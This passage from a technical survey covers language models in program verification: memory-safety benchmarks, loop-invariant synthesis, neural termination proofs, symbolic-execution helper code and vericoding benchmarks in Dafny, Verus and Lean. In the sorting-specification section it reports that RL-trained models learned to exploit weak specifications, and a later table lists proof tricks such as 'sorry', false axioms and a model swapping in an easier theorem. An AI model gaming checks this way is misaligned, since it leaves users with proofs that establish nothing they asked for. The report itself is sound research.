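Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, tested more recent models on 2,786 tasks from SV-COMP 2026 that concern memory errors, memory leaks and integer overflow. Their system, NLForge, starts with the functions that call no others. For each function, a model writes a structured English summary of what the function requires, such as "p must not have been previously freed", and what it does to memory. When the model reaches a function that calls this one, it reads the summary instead of the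 called function's code.

| | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker (tool) | 2,539 | 0 | 247 |
| Symbiotic (tool) | 2,483 | 2 | 301 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,428 | 358 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,391 | 395 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,371 | 415 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2,256 | 530 | 0 |
| UAutomizer (tool) | 1,891 | 0 | 895 |

CPAchecker was right more often than any of the models and was never wrong. The models' only advantage was that they always gave an answer, but this would have left them with very poor scores under SV-COMP's rules. Even if all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors drew the smaller penalty for wrong answers, it would lose 5,728 points before any weighting, more than the 4,856 it could earn at best from its right answers.

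Language models perform much better in the termination study than in NLForge, probably in part because of the agreement rule. NLForge had no such rule, and its models never answered "unknown". A useful follow-up would count how many of its 358 errors disappear when ten answers have to agree. The NLForge paper is also inconsistent about whether a "positive" verdict means a safe program or a faulty one, so it is unclear how many of the errors are missed bugs.

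Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 255 of its 358 errors on programs with linked lists and similar data structures, where it was wrong 31% of the time. CPAchecker also returned "unknown" most often on these programs. The model therefore seems to be weakest on the programs where a team might most want an alternative to the sound tool.

Summaries did not always help either. On a slightly smaller set of tasks, they reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors from 153 to 96 on simple synthetic tests, but raised them from 123 to 212 on data structures. Li and Song point out that a mistake in one summary can spread to every function that relies on it. A conventional tool that works function by function avoids this by proving each summary before using it.

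### A lattice of evidence

Mitchell and Wang accept that a model's judgements can't be made sound when the relevant facts lie outside the code. Their proposal, *agentic interpretation*, uses methods from abstract interpretation to organise those judgements.

Abstract interpretation uses a *lattice*, a set of values with an ordering and a rule for combining any two of them. Intervals form a lattice in which combining [0, 1] with [4, 5] gives [0, 5], the smallest interval that includes both. An abstract interpreter moves up this lattice, from smaller intervals to larger ones, until the intervals stop changing.

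In agentic interpretation, the values describe evidence instead. The analysis breaks a security goal into claims, such as "the parser returns a well-formed object". Each claim has two grades, one for the evidence in its favour and one for the evidence against it, and each grade is none, weak or strong. Combining two assessments keeps the higher grade on each side:

(weak, none) combined with (none, strong) = (weak, strong).

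The result means that someone has found weak evidence for the claim and strong evidence against it.

Mitchell and Wang work through the payment example described earlier, in which the code for the parser and the signature checker is missing. The agent first reads the parser's documentation and finds weak support for the claim that the parser is safe. It then reads the payment code and sees that it never validates the fields it uses. The result now depends on the parser, so the analysis directs the agent to check it again with a narrower question. This time the agent finds a security advisory about malformed objects in that version of the parser. The claim about the parser becomes (weak, strong), and the overall goal is strongly refuted. The advisory and the libraries are invented.

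The procedure must stop, provided that the number of claims has a limit. Grades never go down, and each claim's pair of grades can rise at most four times, so the seven claims in the example allow at most 28 changes. But stopping has a different meaning from the one it has in abstract interpretation:

| | Lattice over program states | Lattice over evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What a value describes | The values a variable may have | The evidence for and against a claim |
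| What moving up means | Allowing for more possible values | Recording more or stronger evidence |
| What a stable result establishes | Every real run is covered, if each step was sound | The agent's grades have stopped changing |

A stable set of intervals is a loop invariant that a solver can check, whereas a stable set of grades records the agent's opinions when it finished. The agent may reach different grades if it examines the claims in a different order. In the basic version, it also can't withdraw a grade that turns out to rest on a misreading, though Mitchell and Wang sketch ways to allow this.

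The record would still be more useful to a reviewer than a one-line verdict, because it lists each claim with its evidence. A reviewer who doubts the verdict on the payment code could look up the advisory in a minute. The May 2026 paper contains no implementation or experiments, so it does not test whether agents grade evidence consistently enough for the grades to mean much.

### When no sound tool applies

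There is little reason to replace the analyser with a model when checking a C program against a precisely stated property. CPAchecker did better than the models in the NLForge experiment, and relying on its answers takes far less trust. The reason to consider unsound analysis is that sound tools can't handle some code. Neither of the two Python symbolic execution tools that Wang and colleagues considered could run on their tests from real repositories. If the only specification is a paragraph of English, or a library's source code is missing, a sound tool may lack the input it needs. The realistic alternatives to using a model are then a human reviewer with too little time, or no review.

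The main difficulty is poor evidence about error rates. All the accuracies above come from programs with available source code and known answers. Nobody has a known answer to a question like "does this undocumented service ever return a negative amount?", so nobody can measure how often a model gets it wrong. Models may make more errors on such questions. When Wang and colleagues examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's failures at finding inputs, the most common cause, in 13 cases, was misunderstanding a library function. Those were standard Python functions with public documentation, and a private library would presumably be harder.

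An unsound analysis is therefore much more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. Unlike a result of "no problems found", a reported problem usually comes with something to check, such as an input to run, a path to follow or an advisory to read, and a false report wastes only the time it takes to check. A team could let a model add warnings to those from its other tools but never remove any, and treat code the model has passed as if nobody had analysed it.

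Teams will find that rule hard to keep. If a model's warnings are usually right, reviewers start to treat no warning as approval, and those with a long queue will spend less time on the changes it didn't flag.

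## Sound tools that check what a model proposes

When a sound tool checks a model's proposals, reviewers can rely on the tool's approval, because a wrong proposal can't make a faulty program pass. For the summation program, for example, a model could predict the pair (i, s) at the top of the loop for n = 3, look for a pattern in its predictions, and send a guessed loop invariant to a solver, which would apply the three checks.

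| Predicted states | Guess | True at the start? | Preserved by each pass? | Proves the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 1) | s = i | Yes | No: (1, 1) leads to (2, 3) | |
| (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 7) | s = 2ⁱ − 1 | Yes | No: (2, 3) leads to (3, 6) | |
| (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 6) | s ≥ i and i ≥ 0 | Yes | Yes | No: it allows i = n = 3 and s = 5 |
| (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 6) | s = i(i+1)/2 and i ≤ n | Yes | Yes | Yes |

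In the first row, the model stopped after two states, which fit too many formulas. In the second, it predicted 7 instead of 6, and the states happened to fit a formula with powers of two. The solver rejects both guesses because it checks them against the program's code, not the predictions. The wrong trace therefore only wastes time.

A perfect trace doesn't guarantee success either. The third guess is an invariant, but it is too weak. The successful guess also needs i ≤ n, which comes from the loop condition rather than the pattern in the numbers, so a model could predict every state correctly and still leave it out.

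GPT-4o made this omission in an example from *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The program sets a to 0, then adds or subtracts 1 on each of m passes through a loop, and the goal is to prove that a ends up between −m and m. GPT-4o correctly bounded a by the number of completed passes but gave no upper limit for the loop counter j. When the researchers told it only that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced the correct bound with the goal itself, −m ≤ a ≤ m. This fails the second check, because a pass that starts with a = m can end with a = m + 1.

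Their tool, LORIS, gives more specific feedback. It asks the model to explain why its invariants prove the goal, has a model translate the main steps of the explanation into formulas, and checks each formula with a solver. In this case the solver rejected the step from "j > m" to "j = m + 1". With that feedback, the model added j ≤ m + 1 and the proof succeeded. Using GPT-4.1, LORIS proved 445 of 460 C programs. A bad translation could make the feedback misleading, but a separate verifier checks the final invariants.

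Models seem to need help repairing incorrect loop invariants. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) reports that models generated up to 78% of the invariants they were asked for but repaired at most 16% of incorrect ones.

### Quokka: testing invariants on longer programs

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, tested models' guesses on 866 problems with loops from SV-COMP. The programs average 52 lines, compared with 18 to 25 in earlier collections. Quokka relies on UAutomizer, which can answer "proved", "refuted" or "unknown", and works as follows:

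1. A language model reads the program and proposes a statement q that should hold at the start of one of its loops.
2. UAutomizer tries to prove q.
3. At the same time, UAutomizer tries to prove the target property in a copy of the program that assumes q. In this copy, a run ends as soon as it violates q.
4. If step 3 refutes the property, Quokka reports that the property is false. If UAutomizer proved q, Quokka reports the result of step 3. Otherwise it reports "unknown".

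Quokka can report a refutation even if q is wrong, because assuming q only removes runs, so any violation that remains also occurs in the original program. Quokka accepts a proof of the property only if q is proved too. Wei and colleagues show that Quokka's "true" and "false" verdicts are always right if UAutomizer's are.

In one example, the goal is to prove that x isn't 700 after a loop. The guess x > 0 is true but doesn't rule out 700, while the guess that x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 does, because 700 is a multiple of 7.

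Quokka is less strict than the three checks for the summation program. The guess must still be true in every run, but UAutomizer can find supporting facts itself. It could therefore accept "s ≥ 0", which fails the second check on its own, by proving that i ≥ 0.

The table shows how many problems each system solved that UAutomizer alone could not solve in the same time. Wei and colleagues ran Quokka, LEMUR and Clause2Inv with GPT-5.2.

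| System | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 250 seconds | 500 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka, best of eight guesses | 41 | 25 | 7 | 3 |
| Clause2Inv | 20 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| LEMUR | 15 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| Loopy | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| LaM4Inv | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The earlier systems filter, recombine or repair a model's guesses, whereas Quokka tests each guess unchanged. This simpler method does better at every time limit except 250 seconds, where it ties with LEMUR. The model's guesses mostly improve speed, since UAutomizer alone, given 500 seconds, solves all but three of the problems that Quokka solves. The model makes more difference on a separate set of hard problems, none of which UAutomizer can solve in ten minutes. Within 500 seconds, Quokka solves 24 of them and LEMUR 20.

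Wei and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which Quokka ran out of time:

| What the model had proposed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The target property itself, or nearly the same statement | 23 |
| A trivial statement, such as a simple bound | 9 |
| A wrong statement | 7 |
| A correct statement, but the target property was false | 6 |
| A strong statement that UAutomizer couldn't use in time | 5 |

Better prediction of execution might have prevented the seven wrong statements. It is less clear that better prediction would have helped with the 32 in the first two rows, where the model needed to find a more useful statement rather than a more accurate one.

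### Neural networks as proofs of termination

A loop invariant shows that the result is right if the program stops. To show that it does stop, a verifier can use a *ranking function*, which assigns a number to each program state. The number must fall by at least a fixed amount on every pass through the loop and never go below some limit. Such a number can't fall forever, so the loop must end.

The quantity n − i, used earlier to explain why the summation program stops, has no lower limit if i can be any whole number. The function max(n − i, 0) fixes this because it is never negative. The loop runs only when i < n, so the function is at least 1 before each pass, and the pass lowers it by 1. For n = 3, its values are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

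Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, trained small neural networks to act as ranking functions:

1. They ran a program on random inputs and recorded the variables at the top of each loop.
2. They trained a network f so that its output falls by at least δ between one recorded state and the next. The design of the network ensures that its output is never negative.
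3. An SMT solver checked whether the output falls by δ on every possible pass, including passes from states that never appeared in the recordings.

For each pair of consecutive states o and o′, the training penalty is

max(f(o′) − f(o) + δ, 0).

With δ = 1, a network whose output falls from 3 to 2 has a penalty of max(2 − 3 + 1, 0) = 0. If the output stays at 3, the penalty is 1. A total penalty of zero means the network behaves like a ranking function on the recorded runs, and the solver then checks whether it does so on all runs.

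One of their examples repeats x = x + 1 while x < y or x < z. No linear formula in x, y and z is a ranking function for this loop, but the network learned

max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0).

From x = 5, y = −3 and z = 10, the values are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

A network with seven neurons proved termination for 84 of 110 standard problems, averaged over five training runs. The conventional tools AProVE and Ultimate proved 98 and 95. On 14 further problems, most of which use multiplication or a logical "or" in their loop conditions, the network proved 13, AProVE 3 and Ultimate 1. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote those 14 problems to expose the tools' strengths and weaknesses, so the result shows that the method can prove termination in cases where the other tools couldn't, but not how often this would matter in ordinary software.

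Runs of some programs give the network too little data to learn from. The loop `while (x > 0) x = -2*x + 10` makes more than one pass only if x starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which random inputs will rarely include. The network can also learn a correct function that the solver can't confirm. If a loop counts i up to 100 and copies i into j on each pass, 100 − i and 100 − j have the same value throughout every recorded run. But the solver's check also covers states in which i and j differ, so it rejects 100 − j unless another tool first proves that i = j.

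Each of these networks learns from real runs of a single program and doesn't predict what the program will do next, so this is not learned simulation. The experiment does show that states from a limited number of runs can lead to a proof about every possible run. A language model's predicted states could replace the recorded ones without making the method unsound, but there would be little reason to use them if the program can run.

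### Helper code for symbolic execution

A symbolic execution tool often gets stuck because its solver can't handle a small piece of the program. Bouras and Mechtaev (2026), in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, have a language model write code to help with just those pieces. Their system, Gordian, first runs KLEE to find branches it can't reach, then asks the model for one of three kinds of helper code:

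- an *inverse*, which calculates the inputs that would make the difficult piece produce a given result
- a *surrogate*, which is a simpler approximation that the solver can handle
- a short list of relevant shapes for a linked data structure, such as a chain or a ring, so that KLEE doesn't have to consider every way its pointers could be arranged

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how an inverse works:

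```
b = (a * a + 6) % 97
if b == 42:
    assert a > 20
```

Gordian replaces the first line with an unknown b, and the solver finds that reaching the assertion requires b = 42. The model's inverse tries every a from 0 to 96 and returns 6 and 91. Running the program shows that the assertion holds for 91 and fails for 6.

An inverse may be only approximate, so Gordian can adjust its results. In one test from a mathematical library, a branch required x to be at least 2 and sin x · cos x to be negative. The solver can't handle sines, so it produced a sine of 10 and a cosine of −1, which is impossible. The inverse returned the closest match, x ≈ 1.67. Gordian moved this to the nearest permitted value, x = 2, and calculated the actual sine and cosine, 0.909 and −0.416. Their product is negative, so the input reaches the branch.

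Before reporting an input, Gordian runs the original program on it. This final run determines which of its findings a user can trust.

| Finding | Is it guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| This input reaches this line | Yes, because Gordian ran the original program |
| This input makes an assertion fail | Yes, for the same reason |
| No input can follow this path | No, if the search relied on helper code that might be approximate or incomplete |
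| The program has no failing inputs | No, because the helper code may have excluded some |

The third row is a loss because "unsatisfiable" in ordinary symbolic execution proves that no input can follow a path, while in Gordian it means only that the tool found none. If the assertion in the example were inside a branch that required a > 100, neither 6 nor 91 would reach it. 103 would, because it leaves the same remainder as 6 when divided by 97, but the inverse never tries it.

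The helper code is often wrong. Of 100 attempts at an inverse, 45 produced an input that reached the target, 22 were incorrect, 15 didn't run or gave unusable output, and 18 were plausible but the search still failed. Gordian still did much better than KLEE. On 53 small programs that each hide a hard-to-reach piece of code, Gordian with Claude 3.7 reached the hidden code in 50, while the best version of KLEE reached it in 21. On the mathematical library, Gordian with GPT-5 covered 90% of the lines, compared with 70% for KLEE.

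ConcoLLMic, which has a language model reason about whole paths, reached 35 of the 53 targets and covered at most 31% of the library. The two systems differ in other ways, but these results suggest that models are more useful for writing helper code than for following long numerical computations.

#### Simulation as a filter

*NEUROTESTGEN* (Zhang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses learned simulation directly in writing tests for Java programs. When a path involves only numbers, an SMT solver finds the input. About 81% of the paths in the paper's 14 projects also involve objects or library calls, and for these a language model proposes an input. A second model traces the program on that input and rejects the input if the trace leaves the intended path. Finally, the system writes a test and runs it.

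A wrong trace might discard a good input or let a bad one through, but it can't make an unreached line count as covered. Since the system runs the tests anyway, tracing can at most avoid some wasted attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system covered 92.9% of lines, while Panta, an earlier system that doesn't solve path conditions first, covered 91.7%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tracing.

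In *RECON*, Bappah, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that uses a model to interpret the conditions under which an Android app performs a sensitive operation. They say they don't aim for full soundness, and the tool has no solver or test run to catch conditions the model misreads. Its explanations may still help someone investigating malware.

### Rules for abstract interpretation

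Gu and colleagues have a language model propose rules for an abstract interpreter and a solver certify them. A simple example is the rule for HardSigmoid, a function that returns 0 for inputs below −3 and 1 for inputs above 3, and rises in a straight line in between. For inputs in [0, 6], a sound rule must therefore give an output range that contains [0.5, 1]. GPT-5 found a sound rule without any counterexamples, GPT-4o needed a few rounds of feedback, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed considerably more.

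A certified rule can still be too broad to be useful. To test for this, Gu and colleagues used the rules to analyse image classifiers and measured the share of correctly classified images that the analysis could prove safe, meaning that no small change to the image would alter the answer. For HardTanh, the model's rule and an expert's rule both reached 95.0% on one network and 84.6% on another. For HardSwish, which had no expert rule, the figure was 11.5%. Either the rule is too broad or that network is easy to fool, and the measurement doesn't show which.

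The solver couldn't handle three smooth functions, GELU, ELU and Sigmoid, so the researchers checked those rules by hand. The guarantee covers only the rules that the solver checked. The paper's description of the GELU rule mistakenly treats GELU as always increasing and uses its values at the two ends of an interval as the bounds. But GELU falls from about −0.004 at −3 to about −0.17 at −0.75, then rises to 0 at 0. For inputs in [−3, 0], the rule as described would give [−0.004, 0], which leaves out −0.17 and is therefore unsound. This is the same mistake as squaring only the endpoints of [−2, 3]. A solver that could reason about GELU would have returned a counterexample such as −0.75.

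All of these tests involve neural networks. An analyser for ordinary software also needs rules for pointers and a way to handle loops of unknown length. The experiments don't show whether models can write good rules for those.

### Simulation, or some other knowledge of code?

In all these systems, the model contributes something useful, but perhaps not by simulating the program. It may instead have recognised a familiar loop, copied a condition from the code, or produced the kind of statement a verifier usually needs. Someone who has seen many proofs would write i ≤ n for the summation program without tracing the loop.

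Training without execution traces can produce large gains. In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) took correct loop invariants in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and damaged them in 26 ways, such as dropping a condition or changing < to ≤. They trained Gemma-4-E4B, a model small enough for an ordinary computer, on the damaged invariants, the verifier's error messages and the correct versions, along with examples in which an invariant was missing. The share of 472 test programs that it could verify at the first attempt rose from 8.1% to 50.8%. A second small model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 9.3% to 53.6%.

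Models can therefore produce better invariants without being taught to simulate. But the result doesn't rule out that these models simulate, because they may already have been able to track program states. The training may then have taught them to express that information in valid Dafny. The original Gemma model reached 26.7% when it could reason before answering, so it had some ability that its immediate answers didn't show.

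The best evidence for training on execution comes from Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*. They ran a symbolic execution tool on C code from public repositories and selected 3,208 traces in which the tool had proved that a bug occurs on every feasible input. They continued the training of Qwen3-8B on these traces, then asked it whether programs from SV-COMP had a given property. These are the shares of real violations it detected:

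| Training | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| Bug traces | 56.7% | 67.3% |

Training on the same C files without the traces made the model worse, so the gain came from the traces rather than the extra code. Training with the traces did lower accuracy on correct programs from 90.7% to 78.0%, because more answers ran out of tokens. Among finished answers, accuracy on correct programs hardly changed, which suggests that the model hadn't simply become more likely to report a bug.

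The experiment leaves the question about certificates open, because the model gave only yes-or-no verdicts. The traces were also symbolic, so they describe conditions on all inputs, as an invariant does. CWM's traces may be less useful for this purpose because each describes a single run.

In the termination study by Sultan and colleagues, CWM supplied valid witnesses somewhat more often than Qwen3-32B, even though about 25% of its witnesses were malformed, compared with 5% of Qwen's. Among well-formed witnesses for correct verdicts, the validator accepted roughly 41% of CWM's and 26% of Qwen's, which would put CWM level with GPT-5. This is encouraging, but the comparison is rough because CWM and Qwen differ in many ways besides the traces.

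There is also evidence that a tool can do the simulating in place of the model. *Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests GPT-4o and GPT-5 on finding invariants for a loop that adds up the first `len` elements of an array. Both proposed 0 ≤ i ≤ `len`, which is false if `len` is negative and the loop never runs. GPT-4o still got this wrong when told to consider that case. The invariant i ≤ n for the summation program would fail in the same way without the requirement that n ≥ 0. The paper's system uses symbolic execution to calculate the exact state when the program reaches the loop, then gives the model a template that begins "if 0 < `len`, then". The model fills in the rest, and a verifier checks it. With the template, the model produced invariants that the verifier accepted.

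#### The missing experiments

No published study appears to have passed readings of a model's hidden states to a verifier. Silva and colleagues, for example, probed coding agents but did not connect the probes to a verification tool. No controlled study seems to have compared how well trace-trained and ordinary models propose invariants.

Such a comparison would start with several copies of one model and give each the same amount of extra training on different material:

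- execution traces
- the same programs without traces
- the same traces with the variable values shuffled, so that they have the right format but the wrong content
- correct invariants and verifier errors, as in the Dafny study

Each copy would propose invariants for the same unfamiliar programs, with the same number of attempts and the same checker. Suppose the copy trained on real traces proved 60 of 100 programs. If the copy trained on shuffled traces proved 59, learning the format would explain almost all of the benefit. If it proved 45, the content of the traces would matter. The researchers should also repeat the test with real program states in the prompt. If the other copies then proved as many programs as the one trained on real traces, a team could get the same benefit by running the program, and learned simulation would be useful only where the program can't be run.

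A probe on a model's hidden states could predict which of the model's candidate invariants the solver will accept, so that the solver can check those first. If the model writes 20 candidates, only one is good, and the solver checks them in random order, it will need 10.5 attempts on average to find the good one. A probe that usually ranked it third would save seven or eight attempts. To show that the hidden states add anything, the probe would have to beat a ranking by the model's own confidence and one by a classifier that sees only the text.

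Even a useful probe wouldn't prove that the model gets its invariants from simulation. An intervention like those in the variable-binding study could test whether it does. Researchers would run a model on the summation program and on a copy that starts with s = 5, then transfer the hidden states that carry the value of s from the copy to the original. If the model uses those states, it should propose s = i(i+1)/2 + 5, even though the original program starts with s = 0. If it still proposes s = i(i+1)/2, it probably took the formula from somewhere else, such as its memory of a familiar loop.

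## Proof checking of whole programs, in benchmarks and in practice

Verifying a program involves writing the code, the specification and the rest of the proof, as well as finding loop invariants. Language models now attempt all of these. *Vericoding* means generating a program together with a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal specification.

### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Most vericoding research uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. The summation program looks like this in Dafny:

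```
method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: int)
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, and the two `invariant` lines are the only proof the model has to write. Dafny turns the method into logical formulas, and an SMT solver does the algebra. If the solver fails, the model gets an error message and can add another invariant or an intermediate step.

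Verus does much the same for Rust, a language common in production software. *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (Zhong and Si, 2025) describes how Verus separates specifications and proofs from executable code. The compiler removes the specifications and proofs, so they don't slow the program down. But the executable code uses the machine's number types, which makes proofs harder. If s is a signed 32-bit integer, Verus rejects the summation program until the specification limits n enough to prevent the overflow described earlier.

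The proof assistant Lean is also a programming language. The model defines the program as a function, states its correctness as a separate theorem, and proves the theorem with commands called *tactics*. Some tactics finish routine steps automatically, but the model has to choose them and plan the argument, such as an induction on n. In return, Lean can express arguments that no SMT solver would find, but the solvers are quicker and more predictable. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Amazon's cloud storage service runs an SMT solver a billion times a day for its security controls.

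A newer tool, Velvet, combines the two approaches inside Lean. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that tests whether a number is not prime by trying divisors up to its square root. Velvet derives 15 conditions from the program, and automatic tools prove 14 of them. The last is the number theory fact that a number above 1 is prime if it has no divisor between 2 and its square root. A person or a model has to prove it in Lean.

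### The 2025 vericoding benchmark

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested nine models on those that passed its quality checks. Each model received a specification with gaps where the code and proof should be. A script checked the model's answer for known ways of cheating, and then the verifier ran. If either check failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in total.

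| Language | Specifications collected | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The Lean percentages leave out a set of 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which GPT-5 solved 38.0%.

Harder problems explain only part of the gap between languages. Of about 160 problems adapted from HumanEval, 93% were solved by at least one model in Dafny, 26% in Verus and 8% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models have been trained mostly on Lean used for mathematics, and that people writing Lean see the state of their proof constantly, while the models were shown it five times. But on 62 problems about arithmetic with very large numbers, the models solved more in Lean (12.9%) than in Verus (4.8%).

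The models usually had little trouble writing the code, and most failures were in the proof. The tasks are small, with solutions typically under 100 lines.

These scores measure how often a model satisfied the specification it received, which was not always the intended one. The researchers inspected a sample of successful answers and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poorly translated from another language, so about a quarter of the sampled proofs did not establish what the original problem required.

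### Later results and whole repositories

Progress since then has been uneven. A master's thesis by Tan (2026), *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a system that splits a Lean proof into smaller goals and repairs failed attempts. With the same underlying model, the system raised the success rate on a pilot set of vericoding tasks from 46.2% to 69.2%. LeetProof, which Feng, Kurin and colleagues built on Velvet, was tested on 50 programming puzzles and fully verified significantly more programs than a system that used Lean alone on the same budget.

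Real repositories are harder because a proof about one function depends on definitions and proven facts scattered across many files. Zhong and Si took 755 proof tasks from four Verus projects, including a distributed database and a security module for virtual machines. In each task, the model had to restore a missing proof without changing the code or the specification. The original proof relies on separate proof functions in 673 of the tasks. Giving models relevant examples and definitions from the repository raised their success rate by 27% in relative terms.

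Tan built a similar benchmark in Lean from the verification of a Rust cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses, and calls the first results weak. Neither benchmark shows much about what the strongest models of late 2026 could do with a large budget, but the mathematical proofs described below suggest they could do a great deal.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

A specification for sorting might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. Dafny, Verus or Lean would correctly accept a proof that the program meets it.

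The obvious repairs leave further gaps. Take the input [3, 1, 1], and consider all 85 lists of up to three numbers from 0 to 3 as possible outputs:

| The output must... | Wrong output that passes | Outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| be in order | [ ] | 35 |
| also have the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] | 20 |
| also contain the same distinct values | [1, 3, 3] | 2 |
| also contain each value equally often | None | 1 |

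Models do exploit gaps like these. Tan trained open models to write Dafny programs by rewarding them when the verifier accepted their answers. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. The verifier made no errors, but training had taught the models to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the weak tasks and let the models revise their answers, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results cover different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the models cheated.

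### Testing the specification

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a specification determines the program's output completely. The usual proof establishes that the program's output satisfies the specification. The researchers add a second proof in the other direction:

1. Take an arbitrary output.
2. Assume only that it satisfies the specification.
3. Ask Dafny to prove that it equals the program's output.

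One of their examples is a program that returns the larger of a and b, with a specification that requires only that the result be at least a. For a = 1 and b = 5, the program returns 5, but the specification also allows 1 or 7. The second proof fails, which shows that the specification is too weak. The same test would reject the first three sorting specifications.

When Zeng and colleagues applied the test to three earlier Dafny benchmarks, only 76%, 61% and 43% of the examples passed. Some of the failures are probably false alarms, since Dafny may fail to prove a true equivalence. In one supposedly faulty example, a method swaps the first and last elements of an array, and the researchers repaired the specification by requiring that the array keep its length. But the length of a Dafny array can't change, so the original specification was probably adequate.

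The test also rejects reasonable specifications that allow several answers. For example, a search for 2 in the list [2, 2, 5] may return either of the first two positions, and most users wouldn't care which.

A more serious limit is that a program can match its specification when both are wrong. A program that always returns 0 passes if its specification requires 0. On a set of new problems, GPT-5 produced equivalent code and specifications 2.65% of the time, more often than the other two commercial models tested, and many of those answers solved a simplified problem. Zeng and colleagues therefore have a model translate the specification back into English so the user can compare it with the request. In their experiments, another model took the user's role.

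LeetProof tests specifications with examples before it writes any code. A model drafts the specification and about ten pairs of inputs and expected outputs. For each pair, the system checks that the specification allows the input, accepts the expected output, and rejects randomly generated outputs that differ from the expected one.

In one puzzle, a program must decide whether a list is sorted apart from a rotation, as [3, 4, 1, 2] is. The first draft of the specification required that *if* the program answers "true", the list has this property, so a program that always answers "false" would satisfy it. The random search showed that the specification accepted both "true" and "false" for the list [1, 2, 3], and the model had to replace "if" with "if and only if". The draft also covered only lists with more than one element, a fault that an example with a single element would have revealed.

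The method found faults in roughly 10% of the human-approved specifications in two existing benchmarks. Feng, Kurin and colleagues also report that 97.4% of the specifications their system generated for one of these benchmarks had the right meaning.

### Run the specification or predict it?

A learned simulation could in principle help people understand a specification by predicting which outputs it accepts for a given input. But if the specification can run, a computer can find these outputs exactly by running it. Checking the 85 candidate outputs for the sorting example takes well under a second.

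Two research groups also chose to test specifications by running them. LeetProof's developers first tried to prove that each example fits the specification, but found that this took far more computation in Lean than random testing. Zeng and colleagues translated specifications into Python and ran them on existing tests. Neither group compared running a specification with asking a model to predict the result, though the model seems unlikely to do better.

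Some specifications can't be run because they make claims about infinitely many values. In those cases, a model could suggest a suspicious output, and a solver or proof checker could confirm that the specification accepts it.

Models could also help by choosing inputs that reveal flaws in a specification. For example, [3, 1, 1] exposes the flaw in the third sorting specification because it contains a repeated number, whereas for [3, 1, 2] that specification allows only the correct answer. Choosing [3, 1, 1] requires knowing what people tend to forget about sorting, but probably not much ability to simulate code.

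The expected output has to come from what the user wants, not from a prediction of what the program returns, because an accurate prediction would include the program's bugs. In LeetProof, the model writes some of the examples, so a misreading of the request could end up in both the specification and its tests. But a person who can't read Lean can still check whether "[3, 1, 1] becomes [1, 1, 3]" is right.

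### How a checked proof can mislead

Weak specifications are one of several reasons why a message that a proof has succeeded may mean less than it seems to.

| Problem | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification demands nothing | The required result is simply "true" | Look for wrong outputs that it accepts |
| No input satisfies the conditions | The program accepts only n with n > 0 and n < 0 | Look for one input that does |
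| Part of the proof is missing | `sorry` in Lean, `assume(false)` in Verus | Reject these commands and list the proof's assumptions |
| The proof relies on an extra axiom | A false statement added as an axiom | Compare the list of axioms with an approved one |
| The model changed the statement | An easier theorem with the same name | Compare it with the original |

The second row is especially misleading because a statement about every allowed input is automatically true if there are no allowed inputs, so the proof succeeds for any program. Missing proofs can have legitimate uses. When LeetProof's random tests find no counterexample, it inserts `sorry` in place of a proof and moves on, which is harmless because those tests aren't part of the final proof.

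An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. According to Lean's documentation, a false axiom makes it possible to prove anything, including 2 = 5, and Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent.

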